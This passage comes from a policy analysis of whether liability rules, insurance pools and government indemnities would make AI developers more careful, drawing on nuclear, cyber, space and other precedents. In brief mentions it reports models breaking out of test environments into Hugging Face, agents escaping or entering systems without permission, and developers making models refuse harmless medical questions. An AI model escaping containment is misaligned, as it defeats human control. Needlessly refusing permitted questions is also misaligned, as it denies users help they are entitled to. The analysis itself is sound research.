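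The study found "suggestive evidence" that immunity reduced spending on hospital patients by 5%, with no measurable harm to them. Much of the reduction seems to have come from fewer diagnostic tests, according to *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*, an interview about the research. The interview also describes the effect of lawsuits on national health spending as limited.

This result complicates the case for liability, because doctors responded to the threat of lawsuits with additional care that had no detectable benefit. A developer worried about lawsuits might similarly run tests that would impress a jury but reveal little about the model, or make its model refuse harmless medical questions. Such precautions would cost money and make the model less useful without preventing accidents.

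The study is weaker evidence that immunity is safe. A rare but serious injury might not show up in the data, even if immunity made it more likely. The doctors still had to follow professional standards, and they treated their patients face to face. Illinois's SB 3444 would have offered AI developers immunity for the worst disasters. A developer's customers might not notice that it had cut back on safety until such a disaster happened.

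### Why AI catastrophes are different

Researchers could measure the effect of Michigan's switch because tanks leaked often. The state had about 26,000 sites and, at its original leak rate, roughly 1,700 leaks a year. If five AI developers each had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, they would cause one every 20 years on average. A law that reduced the risk by 23% would change this to one every 26 years, and it would take many centuries of data to tell the two rates apart.

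Fuel tank owners also knew how to reduce the risk. An old steel tank is likely to corrode, a double-walled tank made of other materials is much safer, and an insurer can easily check which kind a station has. AI researchers disagree about which precautions would prevent a catastrophe. An insurer could charge less to a developer that monitored its agents or tested its models for longer, but it would not know how much either precaution reduced the risk of the worst accidents. Liability might therefore lead a developer to spend more on safety without ensuring that it spent the money well.

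The size of the effects is another reason for caution. In the earlier hypothetical, a developer that could pay in full was one-fifth as likely to cause a catastrophe as one with $10 billion of assets. The studies of fuel tanks and factories found differences of only roughly 5% to 23%. Larger changes in liability might have larger effects, but these studies cannot show how much larger.

#### Which developers would change?

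An insurance requirement could affect large AI developers as well as small ones, even though the large drillers in Texas hardly changed. A large driller could pay for the damage it was likely to cause. A developer with $10 billion of assets resembles a small driller if it could cause a $100 billion accident.

Texas could also lose its worst drillers without losing much oil, because larger and safer companies took over most of the production. An insurance requirement for AI would have the same benefit if it drove out the least careful developers. But with only a handful of frontier developers, nobody could be sure that the richest were also the most careful. Each exit would also leave fewer companies to share losses through an industry pool.

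Selling assets to avoid liability could be even easier in AI than in oil. A driller that sells a well gives up the well's future income, but a developer can license a copy of a model to a thinly funded company and keep using the original. The Future of Life Institute's model legislation would cover one form of this, releasing a model's weights. Without such a rule, the company running the most dangerous version of a model might be the least able to pay for the harm.

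#### Is there direct evidence from AI?

No published study from 2025 or 2026 shows that legal exposure changed a frontier developer's precautions against catastrophe. Such a study would be hard to design. Michigan's law affected gas stations in Michigan, so researchers could compare them with stations in Illinois. If Rhode Island made developers strictly liable, OpenAI would probably not build a safer model just for that state. If it changed the model it sold everywhere, researchers would have no unaffected group for comparison.

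Changes that a company makes after an incident are also hard to attribute to liability. If OpenAI improved its test environments after its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the threat of a lawsuit might have been one reason, but the company would also have wanted to avoid bad publicity, new regulation and losing control of its models again.

There is better evidence that developers pay attention to their legal exposure. OpenAI and Anthropic limit their liability in customer contracts, and OpenAI supported SB 3444. Both actions reduce what a company might owe without making its models safer.

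Researchers could learn more from smaller failures than from waiting for a catastrophe. AI agents may escape from test environments or enter computer systems without permission often enough to count, and researchers could use incident reports to check whether these failures became rarer after a developer bought insurance or lost a lawsuit. The comparison would work only if developers reported incidents consistently, and greater liability could give them a reason to report fewer. Even with consistent reporting, a fall in small incidents would suggest a lower risk of catastrophe only if the same precautions reduced both.

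## Whether insurers supervise the companies they insure

An insurer that has promised to pay for up to $500 million of damage caused by an AI developer has a financial reason to care about the developer's safety, and its policy can give it the right to inspect the developer. Weil and Trout both expect insurers to do much of the checking that a regulator might otherwise do. Skeptics reply that insurers in other fields have often collected premiums and checked very little.

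### How an insurer can supervise

An insurer has several ways to influence a customer's behavior:

- It can charge careful customers less, as Michigan's private insurers did for new fuel tanks.
- It can refuse to cover a company that lacks a particular safeguard. Cyber insurers, for example, often insist on multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password.
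- It can inspect or monitor its customers. Some car insurers, for example, record how people drive.
- It can pay for research. American car insurers funded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, founded in 1959, whose crash tests have shaped the design of cars.
- It can lobby for stricter rules, as car insurers did when they wanted airbags to be mandatory.

An insurer has a reason to reduce its customers' risk, even though that risk is why they buy insurance. Once it has sold a policy, it keeps the money it would have spent on any claim it prevents. Lower risk also lets it charge less than its competitors. The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue made the best-known case for insurers as regulators in 2012. In the condensed version that the Cato Institute published, they argue that government regulators usually have no better information than insurers and, unlike insurers, earn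 no more for doing the job well.

*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) gives the example of American factories. Laws of the 1910s made employers liable for injuries to their workers, and insurers sent in inspectors and safety engineers. Injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Machines also improved in those years, and there was no comparison group of uninsured factories, so this is weaker evidence of insurers' effect than the fuel tank study.

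Insurance can make a company less careful, a problem called moral hazard, so an insurer's supervision improves safety only if it more than offsets that effect. Trout argues in a 2025 article that insurers achieve this more often with rare, very large losses than with small, frequent ones. He cites studies in which insurance against routine pollution had little benefit or made firms more careless, while insurance against oil spills and leaking storage tanks made them more careful. The tank studies fit his distinction poorly, since the leaks were small and frequent.

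### The nuclear insurers

Supporters of supervision by insurers rely most on the example of nuclear power. American Nuclear Insurers, an insurance pool, employs permanent staff engineers who regularly inspect each plant and give it a rating that affects its premium. Citing a 2022 dissertation by John Gudgel, Trout adds that the pool shares its inspection reports and recommendations with the plants' owners.

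These inspections seem cheap compared with the risk, because the pool has to pay for them, and for any claims, out of premiums that average 0.3% of the amount insured. Reactors change slowly, so an engineer who inspected a plant last year already knows most of what is there. An inspector of frontier models would have much more to learn each year.

The reactor owners' mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's self-regulatory body. INPO inspects plants and shares the best practices it finds with other members. When one utility ignored its warnings, INPO took the unusual step of showing them to the utility's board and to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The utility's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

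Trout writes that outside observers have judged INPO very effective, citing a 1996 book by Joseph Rees on nuclear safety after Three Mile Island. Trout also credits insurers with part of a fall of more than 90% in critical safety incidents at American plants. How large a part is hard to say, because the NRC regulated the same plants throughout and no American plant operated without these insurers to allow a comparison. INPO also got its way in the case of the two executives partly by going to the NRC.

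NEIL's membership rule has another explanation, which may not apply to AI. NEIL pays for damage to its members' own plants, so it has good reason to prevent accidents even if outsiders never sue. Most of the loss from an AI catastrophe would fall on outsiders, so an AI mutual would be as strict as NEIL only if the law made its members pay for that loss.

### The cyber insurers

Cyber insurance covers companies for hacking, data theft and ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) recounts that in October 2012, the Department of Homeland Security asked a group of experts how to help the market grow. At the time, the department expected insurers to learn from past claims which security measures worked, then offer discounts to companies that adopted them.

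The cyber insurance market grew, but insurers did not learn much about their customers' security. Most relied on long questionnaires. A company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication even if it had forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts. Because insurers could not tell good security from bad, most based premiums on a company's revenue and industry. A company that spent $1 million on better security might pay the same premium as before.

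Competition made cyber insurers reluctant to inspect their clients more closely. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) report that many kept using questionnaires, although more accurate methods existed, because they did not want to upset clients. Schwarcz and Wolff expect brokers and clients to put the same pressure on AI insurers, who might lose a customer to a competitor if they insisted on a thorough inspection. They also note that a surge of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised cyber insurers, who doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

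Some insurers made it harder to learn from attacks. They supplied lawyers to manage the investigation after an attack, and those lawyers sometimes did not want anyone to record which safeguards had been missing, because victims could use the record in court. This saved the insurer money on lawsuits, but neither the insurer nor its customer learned how to prevent the next attack.

Trout accepts much of this history but thinks cyber insurers have recently improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously for weaknesses, with help from cloud companies that already hold much of the information. They have also agreed on some safeguards that every customer should have. Even a premium based only on size rises as a company does more of a risky activity, so it could slow the AI race somewhat even if it doesn't reward any particular precaution.

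The improvement shows that insurers can learn to check more, though Trout offers no figures on whether their customers now suffer fewer attacks. Scanning also works best for faults that an outsider can recognize, such as outdated software. An insurer would need access to the developer's unreleased models, and people who knew what to try, to discover that an AI agent could escape from a test environment.

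Trout and his critics agree that companies should have to report incidents, so that lawyers cannot hide them and insurers can learn from them. In 2022, Congress passed a law requiring such reports for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, ten years after the Department of Homeland Security consulted its experts. Schwarcz and Wolff would require reports of AI incidents sooner, and would have regulators require audits and tests instead of waiting for insurers to do so.

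### Would a compulsory pool remove the obstacles?

Schwarcz and Kenneth Abraham had already made a more general case against relying on insurers in 2022, and Trout summarizes the obstacles they found. If an insurer spends $2 million teaching a customer to prevent accidents, a competitor can then offer that customer a lower premium, because the customer is now a better risk and the competitor has no training costs to recover. Research has the same problem, since every insurer benefits from it and each would prefer the others to pay. Customers may also resent being told what to do, and an insurer that gives bad safety advice can be sued for it.

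Trout replies that these obstacles come from competition and from customers' freedom to leave, and that neither would exist if developers had to buy catastrophe insurance from a single pool. The pool would keep the benefit of its own research, and a developer that disliked an inspection could not switch insurers. Trout adds in his 2025 article that a law directing all claims to the developer would protect the insurer from lawsuits over its advice. Abraham and Schwarcz accept that mutuals and specialized insurers do better than general ones, so the two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest.

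Trout was an independent researcher when he first made this argument, but his current employer, AIUC, would benefit if more people thought of insurers as good supervisors. He discloses his employment and says that he finished the research for his later article before joining AIUC and that the company did not fund it.

Trout also warns that, under a negligence rule, a pool could save money by leaving the industry's safety standards where they are. Courts often decide whether a company was careful by comparing it with the rest of its industry. If one pool insured every frontier developer and paid for research that produced a better way to contain agents, courts might expect all of them to use it, and the pool would have to pay for harm caused by any member that hadn't. Trout expects such an insurer to help the worst developers catch up without asking the best ones to improve. His solution is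 strict liability, under which a low industry standard is no defense. But Calo expects courts to apply negligence to AI, so a pool without a new liability law might hold safety back.

A pool would also have to know which dangers to look for. Trout finds that insurers have priced known dangers, such as nuclear accidents, fairly well even with little data, but did badly when they had not thought of the danger. The attacks of 11 September 2001, which cost them $32.5 billion, and the long business closures during the COVID-19 pandemic both took them by surprise. He suggests requiring insurers to work through possible AI disasters in advance, as the federal terrorism insurance program does for attacks. This would help with disasters someone had already imagined, such as an AI agent attacking a power grid.

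### The AI insurance market in late 2026

Insurers have so far responded to AI mainly by preparing to exclude it from coverage. CSIS counted more than 60 insurers filing for AI exclusions. It also cites a report of 23 April 2026 by the news site The Information, which found that state regulators had approved more than 80% of requests by large insurers' subsidiaries to exclude AI damage from corporate policies. Insurers can choose whether to use an approved exclusion, and many companies still have older policies that don't mention AI and are generally understood to cover it. The exclusions will take effect as those policies expire.

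Neither arrangement produces much supervision. An insurer that excludes AI has no reason to examine a hospital's use of it. An insurer whose policy covers AI without mentioning it does have a reason, but may not realize that it is covering AI. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of the underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey, only one in five businesses said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The surveys asked different people different questions, but they suggest many underwriters are guessing about how well their customers manage AI risk.

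In 2025 the Geneva Association, a research body funded by the insurance industry, tested generative AI against the nine criteria that insurers have used for decades to decide whether they can cover a risk. According to CSIS, generative AI failed three of them. Insurers cannot put an upper limit on the possible loss, do not know how often losses will occur, and know much less than their customers do about which models are in use and how well anyone controls them. CSIS describes most or all of the other six criteria as under strain. It considers insurers' lack of information about their customers the most basic problem, because the other problems would be easier to solve if insurers could see their customers' safeguards.

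#### Specialist policies and AIUC-1

A few insurers sell policies that name AI, and some check the AI or how the customer governs it before selling. CSIS reports that Munich Re insures the performance of an AI mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself. Beazley's underwriters ask customers a standard set of questions about how they govern their AI. In June 2026, CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its products. These specialist policies cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. Even OpenAI's reported $300 million of cover is small compared with the multibillion-dollar lawsuits that insurers have balked at covering, according to Trout.

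AIUC goes furthest in using insurance to set rules. Companies must meet the requirements of its standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, and testers recheck their agents every quarter. Frequent tests make sense because the technology changes so fast. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of task agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, the newest agents could handle tasks about eight times as long by the end of a yearly certificate, but less than twice as long by the next quarterly test.

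Testing also gives AI insurers an advantage over the first nuclear insurers, who could not cause a meltdown to study it. A tester can attack an agent thousands of times a day and count how often it leaks a customer's data. Trout and colleagues want insurers to use such results in place of the claims records they lack. The method suits common failures but is much less informative about a failure that would happen once in 10 million tasks, or only when thousands of agents work together.

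AIUC-1 also applies to agents, while the worst dangers may arise earlier, when a developer is training or testing a new model. Policies sold to companies that use agents may give insurers no stake in that stage. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses caused by a failure at the company supplying the underlying model, since one such failure could bankrupt an insurer. An insurer that followed this advice would have no reason to check whether OpenAI or Anthropic had tested its model properly, and would examine only what the customer had built with it.

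#### Are the fears exaggerated?

Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, are optimistic about insuring AI largely because cyber insurance also began with a few small policies and is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States. They want courts and insurers to consider each kind of liability separately, because a problem with insuring bad financial advice from a chatbot need not prevent insurance for injuries caused by a robot.

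Trout and colleagues think policies for AI agents could have limits in the billions of dollars by 2030 if insurers worked together on data, standards and testing, but they expect that covering catastrophes would require a separate mutual insurer or government support.

Cyber insurance is the main precedent both for Abraham and Sharkey's optimism and for Schwarcz and Wolff's pessimism. Both pairs can be right, because whether insurers can profit from cyber policies is a separate question from whether they make their customers more secure. Insurers earn good money from these policies by charging large companies more than small ones and limiting what they could lose in a single attack, without needing to improve anyone's security. If AI insurance grows in the same way, victims will have more money to claim, but developers may face no more scrutiny than they do now.

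### What a $50 million policy gives an insurer to lose

An insurer whose policy pays at most $50 million has little reason to examine a developer that could cause $50 billion of harm, because it would pay only a thousandth of the loss. Suppose the chance of such an accident is 1% a year, and a thorough inspection would lead to repairs that cut it to 0.5%. The repairs would save society an average of $250 million a year, but they would save the insurer only $250,000.

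| Limit of the policy | Insurer's expected payment before repairs | Insurer's expected saving from repairs |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $500,000 | $250,000 |
| $500 million | $5 million | $2.5 million |
| $2 billion | $20 million | $10 million |
| $20 billion | $200 million | $100 million |

If the inspection cost $5 million a year, it would pay for itself only once the limit passed $1 billion. Several insurers could share the cost, but each would prefer that another do the work. If six insurers each provided $50 million of a $300 million package, together they would save only $1.5 million.

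The insurer with $50 million at stake might still check for ordinary failures, since it would expect to pay for those more often. Weil thinks such checks would catch some of the weaknesses that lead to catastrophes. But the insurer may have nothing at stake in the worst cases. Trout considers it almost certain that existing policies exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. Under such exclusions, an insurer would pay nothing if an AI agent shut down a power grid.

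Trout's conversations with insurers suggest thresholds similar to those in the table. Insurers give much more attention to policies with limits above about $100 million than to smaller ones. For AI catastrophes, he thinks a few insurers might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover, for a yearly premium of 6% to 10% of the limit. He expects the market to fail much beyond $500 million. These figures are informal estimates, but they imply that insurers would stop selling cover before they had enough at stake to justify a $5 million inspection.

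#### Who would pay for the repairs?

Finding a weakness is useful only if the developer then fixes it. Suppose the repairs would cost the developer $100 million. If it had a $2 billion policy with a premium equal to the expected claims, the repairs would lower that premium by $10 million, so the developer would rather leave the weakness alone and pay the higher premium. The discount would cover the repairs only if the policy limit were at least $20 billion, which is about the most Trout thinks commercial insurers could provide for one company.

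Insurers charge extra when they cannot tell how likely an accident is, and this could make the reward for repairs larger. With a premium of 10% of the limit, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year. If the insurer halved the premium after the repairs, the developer would recover the $100 million it spent on them within a year. But an insurer that cannot tell how likely an accident is would probably not believe that the repairs had halved the chance of one.

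An insurer that can refuse cover can require repairs without offering a discount. If the law barred an uninsured developer from operating and only one pool sold the insurance, the pool could demand the repairs because the developer could not buy cover elsewhere. The pool would gain $10 million a year by doing so. A limit of $2 billion could therefore be enough with a compulsory pool, while even $10 billion might not be enough in a competitive market. The pool could also demand $100 million of repairs that saved society much less than they cost, so someone would have to supervise the pool too.

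#### Trout's two mandates

Trout warns that a badly designed insurance requirement would achieve little. If the law made many companies carry about $100 million of cover for all kinds of AI harm, insurers would compete for the new business, exclude catastrophes if they could, and wait to learn from claims what to charge. No insurer would build an organization to study the worst risks.

He would instead require a few frontier developers to carry at least $2 billion of insurance for named catastrophic risks, with no exclusions for weapons or infrastructure. Only insurers with strong credit ratings would qualify. He doubts that any insurer would volunteer, so he suggests that the government encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, and threaten to make existing insurers cover them through a joint pool if the developers do not form one. Losses above the limit would still fall on the developer,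 the victims or a federal backstop.

Trout would also bar developers from meeting the requirement with a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent company. Google and Microsoft already use captives for other risks. If Google's captive paid a $2 billion claim, Google's shareholders would bear the loss, as they would without insurance, and the captive's managers would report to the company they were supposed to supervise. A captive could pass some of the risk to outside reinsurers, which sell insurance to insurers, and they might scrutinize Google more closely. But if they took on only $50 million of the risk, they would have as little reason to inspect Google as any other insurer with $50 million at stake.

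## Whether a government that bears the loss watches more closely

A government that had promised to pay for most of a $100 billion accident would gain far more by preventing it than an insurer whose policy pays at most $50 million. A federal backstop for AI might therefore lead to closer oversight of developers. Five existing American schemes show that this sometimes happens, but not because the government has more to lose.

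### When inspections pay for themselves

Suppose an AI accident would do $100 billion of harm and has a 0.5% chance of happening in any year. Inspections costing $200 million a year would cut the chance to 0.2%. They would prevent $300 million of expected harm, so society would gain $100 million. But a government that cared only about its own budget would count only its share of the loss, g. It would pay for the inspections only if

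g × $300 million > $200 million

or, in other words, if its share was more than two-thirds. A government that bore half the loss would be spending $200 million to save itself $150 million.

Officials may also care about losses that fall on other people. If they valued a dollar of someone else's loss at 50 cents, they would pay for the inspections whenever the government's share of the loss was above one-third. If the law made developers pay for their own inspections, the government would gain from them however small its share was. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, recovers most of its budget from fees on the companies it licenses.

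A larger government share also means that the developer loses less if an accident happens. The table uses the earlier example of a developer that can spend nothing, $100 million or $300 million on care, which results in a 1%, 0.5% or 0.2% chance of an accident, respectively. It assumes that the developer can pay its share of the loss and that inspections remove 60% of the remaining risk.

| Government's share | Developer's share | Developer's spending on care | Does the government inspect? | Chance of an accident | Total cost to society |
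|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | $300 million | No | 0.2% | $500 million |
| 40% | 60% | $100 million | No | 0.5% | $600 million |
| 70% | 30% | $100 million | Yes | 0.2% | $500 million |
| 85% | 15% | $0 | Yes | 0.4% | $600 million |

An accident is most likely when the government bears 40% of the loss, because the developer has already cut its precautions but the government does not yet have enough at stake to inspect. At 70%, inspections make up for the precautions that the developer dropped. At 85%, the developer takes no precautions at all, and inspections cannot fully make up for them.

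*Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance*, a memo about private insurance, describes how an AI developer might take less care. The developer might test its models less thoroughly, release more autonomous ones sooner and take longer to fix problems after an incident. It might also favor safeguards that are easy to show to an insurer over those that reduce the danger most. One remedy in the memo is coinsurance, where the developer pays a fixed percentage of each loss. A government could also use coinsurance. In the table, a developer that keeps 30% of the loss still spends $100 million on care, while one that keeps 15% spends nothing.

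### Why governments may not follow the model

Governments often pay after a disaster even if they never promised to. Trout made this point about AI in 2024, and Trout and colleagues add that the leading AI-related companies account for about three-quarters of the S&P 500's returns since ChatGPT's launch. A government might rescue such companies to protect the economy as well as the victims. If officials already expect to bear 70% of a loss, a formal promise to pay that share gives them no new reason to inspect.

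Japan's experience shows that strict liability in law doesn't prevent a bailout. TEPCO, the owner of the Fukushima nuclear plant, faced unlimited liability for an accident. After the 2011 disaster, the government financed compensation through a state-backed fund and took control of the company. The prospect of a huge bill had not produced good oversight beforehand. The nuclear regulator was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025), a paper on safety documentation for AI, cites research that found Japanese nuclear governance encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge.

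The agency that inspects may also be different from the one that pays. If the NRC missed a fault in a reactor and the damage exceeded the industry's funds, Congress would have to decide whether to provide more money. The timing of the costs further weakens the incentive to inspect. In the example, an administration could save $800 million over four years by canceling the inspections, with only about a 2% chance of an accident in that time.

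### Civil nuclear power

In 1954, Congress made the Atomic Energy Commission responsible for both helping private companies build reactors and making sure the reactors were safe. From 1957, the government also bore most of the insured risk. Its $500 million indemnity was 89% of the $560 million available for an accident, well above the two-thirds in the example.

Oversight was still lenient in some important cases. In 1956, the commission's safety advisers said they lacked the evidence to conclude that a new type of reactor near Detroit would be safe. The commission let construction begin anyway, and the government kept supporting the reactor after the indemnity took effect. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, but the accident did not harm the public. In 1974, Congress split the commission, giving safety regulation to the new NRC and the promotion of nuclear power to what later became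 the Energy Department.

#### Stricter oversight after the indemnity shrank

By the time of the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the government's share of the $560 million had fallen below one-fifth. Private insurers had $140 million available, according to the NRC. This was more than enough to cover the claims, so the government paid nothing under its indemnity.

Oversight then became much stricter. A presidential commission concluded that the NRC had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. The NRC expanded its program of resident inspectors, who work full-time at a plant. It also began to require owners to insure against the cost of cleaning up a damaged reactor, because it feared that they could not afford the work. The minimum coverage is now $1.06 billion at each site.

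The NRC's closer supervision continued after the federal indemnity for large reactors ended in 1982, which is the opposite of what the model predicts. Fear of another accident explains the closer supervision better than the government's financial exposure does.

An implicit bailout could explain some of the continuing oversight. If an accident like Fukushima caused $200 billion in damage and Congress paid everything above the industry's $47.8 billion limit, the government would bear 76% of the loss, although the money would not come from the NRC's budget.

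#### How large is the subsidy?

Estimates of what the liability limit is worth to reactor owners vary widely. The economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put it at about $22 million per reactor a year under the rules adopted in 1988. In 2008, the Congressional Budget Office put it at about $600,000. Across 95 reactors, the first estimate implies a subsidy of about $2.1 billion a year and the second about $57 million. The estimates differ so much partly because too few severe accidents have happened to calculate how often one would exceed the limit.

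On the lower estimate, the claims the government can expect to pay are too small to explain its inspections, because the NRC's budget is more than $900 million a year. The NRC also protects people from harm that the government would never have to pay for.

Congress has given up one opportunity to revise the bargain. In 2021, the NRC recommended renewing Price-Anderson for only ten years instead of the usual 20, because new reactor designs were about to arrive (law firm Morgan Lewis, *NRC Concludes No Major Congressional Changes Necessary to Price-Anderson Act*, 2021). Congress instead extended the Act by 40 years, to the end of 2065 (Morgan Lewis, *Congress Gives 40-Year Extension for Price-Anderson Nuclear Liability Framework*, 2024). Congress can still change the law at any time, but the industry no longer needs Congress to renew it every decade or two.

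### Energy Department contractors

The Energy Department hires companies and universities to run nuclear weapons plants, laboratories and cleanup projects. If their work causes a nuclear accident in the United States, the department pays the damages, up to about $13.7 billion in 2018 prices. The department must pay even if the contractor was grossly negligent or engaged in willful misconduct, according to its *Price-Anderson Act Report to Congress* (2023). Contractors do not buy insurance for this liability or pay the government a fee for covering it.

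The Department of Energy bore the whole loss, so it had a strong financial reason to inspect its weapons contractors, but it did not inspect them well enough at Rocky Flats, a weapons plant near Denver. FBI and Environmental Protection Agency officers raided the plant in 1989, and its operator, Rockwell, later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes and paid an $18.5 million fine. Nearby landowners sued over plutonium contamination, and the long case ended in a $375 million settlement. Neither of the agencies that raided the plant had to pay the damages or produce weapons.

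#### Penalties in return for the indemnity

Congress linked the indemnity to oversight when it renewed it in 1988. It required the Department of Energy to include the indemnity in every contract with a risk of nuclear liability, and raised the amount from $500 million to $9.43 billion. It also let the department fine contractors, subcontractors and suppliers for breaking nuclear safety rules. The department's *Background Information* describes this enforcement as part of Congress's agreement to continue the indemnity.

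The department was slow to use its new power. It published the procedures in August 1993 but did not begin the enforcement program until 1996, eight years after the law passed. GAO's *Nuclear Safety*, a summary from Congress's audit office, reports that the department took 33 enforcement actions between 1996 and 1998 and assessed more than $1.8 million in penalties.

The Department of Energy's *2000 Annual Report* gives an example of the failures inspectors looked for. The department fined the company running the Savannah River weapons site $220,000 for failing to follow procedures, check welds properly and carry out adequate radiation surveys, and for leaving known problems unresolved after a worker received too much radiation in 1996. The fine was less than a thousandth of the Rocky Flats settlement.

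GAO found in *DOE's Nuclear Safety Enforcement Program* (1999) that some nonprofit contractors did not have to pay about $605,000 of the $1.8 million in early penalties, because the 1988 law exempted them. The Energy Department wanted to extend the exemption to every nonprofit contractor, arguing partly that they would not risk their own assets. GAO (2001) replied that almost all of them could now earn a fee on top of their costs and could use it to pay fines. Congress removed the exemption in 2005, but capped a nonprofit's penalties in any year at its fees under the contract.

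#### Did enforcement make contractors safer?

GAO's *Department of Energy*, a summary of the 1999 audit, found that the program made safety problems more visible and put more emphasis on correcting them. This is useful evidence from an auditor outside the department, but it does not show how many accidents the program prevented, because GAO had no comparison group of similar indemnified contractors who faced no penalties.

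Later evidence is mixed. The Department of Energy's *2003 Annual Report* shows between six and 12 enforcement actions a year from 1999 to 2003. *GAO Report Confirms DOE Has Failed to Protect Whistleblowers*, by the advocacy group POGO, says a later audit found that contractors' employees had weak protection and that the department used its enforcement powers infrequently. One employee told the auditors that managers would "make an example" of anyone who challenged them. Inspectors are more likely to miss a danger if workers who know about it are afraid to speak.

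The department says the indemnity gives contractors more reason to work safely. Everyone with an indemnity agreement must follow the department's safety rules, and the department argues that good contractors would refuse the work without the indemnity. It also keeps its enforcement office separate from the program offices, where concerns about budgets and schedules could conflict with safety. These are reasonable arguments for pairing an indemnity with oversight. But the department was assessing its own program, and most of the supporting comments came from the nuclear industry and contractors that benefit from the indemnity.

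It also argues that covering the losses itself is cheaper than insurance. In 1998, insurers suggested they might cover each facility for up to $200 million, at a premium of $500,000 to $2 million a year. Insurance for 60 main contractors would have cost $30 million to $120 million a year and provided about 2% of the protection the government did. Insurers have since declined to cover existing facilities.

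The department has paid less than its estimate of those premiums, but it has not had to pay for a catastrophe. Even a small accident can be expensive. In 2019, a subcontractor broke open a sealed source of radioactive cesium at the University of Washington. The release was tiny compared with that of a reactor accident, but more than 200 people had to move their work and the total cost was about $150 million.

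### Commercial space launch

The United States created its scheme for commercial launches in 1988. A company must get a license from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and buy insurance against damage to other people and government property. According to *Insurance in Safety-Critical Industries*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the FAA bases the required amount on the maximum probable loss from the launch. For other people's losses, the requirement cannot exceed $500 million or the most insurers will sell at a reasonable cost, whichever is lower.

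If a rocket launch causes damage beyond the insurance the FAA requires, the government may pay up to $1.5 billion more in 1988 dollars, or roughly $4 billion today. The launch company is liable for anything above that. For example, if the FAA required $200 million of insurance and a rocket did $2 billion of damage, the insurer would pay the first $200 million and the government could pay the other $1.8 billion.

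A government that could bear 90% of that loss probably still has little financial reason to inspect, because an accident this costly should be extremely unlikely. FAA rules define the maximum probable loss to other people as the largest loss that has at least a one-in-10-million chance of happening. If the estimate is right and the $500 million ceiling does not apply, the government's expected cost is less than about $400 per launch, which is too little to justify hiring inspectors.

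The FAA's calculation of maximum probable loss could be badly wrong, and GAO urged the agency in 2012 to update its method. The government could also face a much larger expected cost from launches whose maximum probable loss exceeds the ceiling on required insurance.

In practice the FAA supervises launches closely. After SpaceX's first Starship test damaged its launchpad and scattered debris in April 2023, the FAA kept the rocket grounded while it reviewed the accident. It identified 63 corrective actions and still had to approve a new license before the next flight. The government did not have to pay any claims under the indemnity.

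Government oversight of private space launches originated in treaties that predate the US indemnity for launch companies. A 1967 treaty requires countries to authorize and supervise private space activities, and a 1972 treaty makes the launching country liable for damage on the ground. The United States therefore already bore part of the risk when Congress introduced licensing in 1984, four years before the indemnity. This supports the idea that a government watches an industry more closely when it could have to pay, but it is weaker evidence that the indemnity added any oversight.

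The FAA also has to promote commercial launches, much as the Atomic Energy Commission had to promote reactors. It still inspects launches closely, so a promotional role does not always lead to neglect. But rockets fail often and publicly, which gives the agency a reason to stay careful. An AI regulator may get fewer such warnings, because a fault in a model could stay hidden for much longer.

### Terrorism insurance

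The federal terrorism insurance program is the clearest case of a government committing public money without inspections. Congress created the program in 2002, requiring insurers to offer the cover they had withdrawn after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and promising to share their losses from attacks that the Treasury certified as terrorism.

Under the terms Congress adopted in 2019, an insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the covered lines. The government then pays 80% of the rest, up to an overall program limit of $100 billion a year. If an insurer with a $1 billion deductible lost $10 billion in an attack, the government would initially pay $7.2 billion, or 72%. After most attacks, the Treasury would have to recover its payments through a charge on business insurance policies. After a very large attack, taxpayers could permanently bear a substantial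 part of the cost.

The program does not charge insurers in advance. It also does not require anyone to inspect the insured buildings, or require owners to make them safer. The Treasury collects data about the market instead. According to Trout and colleagues, the government's promise gave private insurers the confidence to return to the market, but there is also evidence of moral hazard.

The government tries to prevent terrorism through the police and intelligence agencies, because an attacker usually affects the risk more than a building's owner does. This is less true of AI, because developers can make their models harder to misuse or steal. A program that paid for AI losses without inspecting developers would ignore the companies best able to prevent those losses.

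### Childhood vaccines

In the early 1980s, lawsuits over a whooping cough vaccine led manufacturers to leave the market and raised fears of shortages. Congress responded in 1986 by creating a compensation program for people injured by childhood vaccines. Injured people must apply to the program before suing a manufacturer, and the program can pay them without proof that anyone was careless.

A tax on vaccines finances the federal vaccine injury compensation program, which had paid more than $5 billion by 2025. The tax is 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents, so it is $2.25 for a dose of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. Because buyers of vaccines provide most of the money, the government saves little of its own by preventing injuries. The tax also does not fall when a manufacturer makes a safer vaccine.

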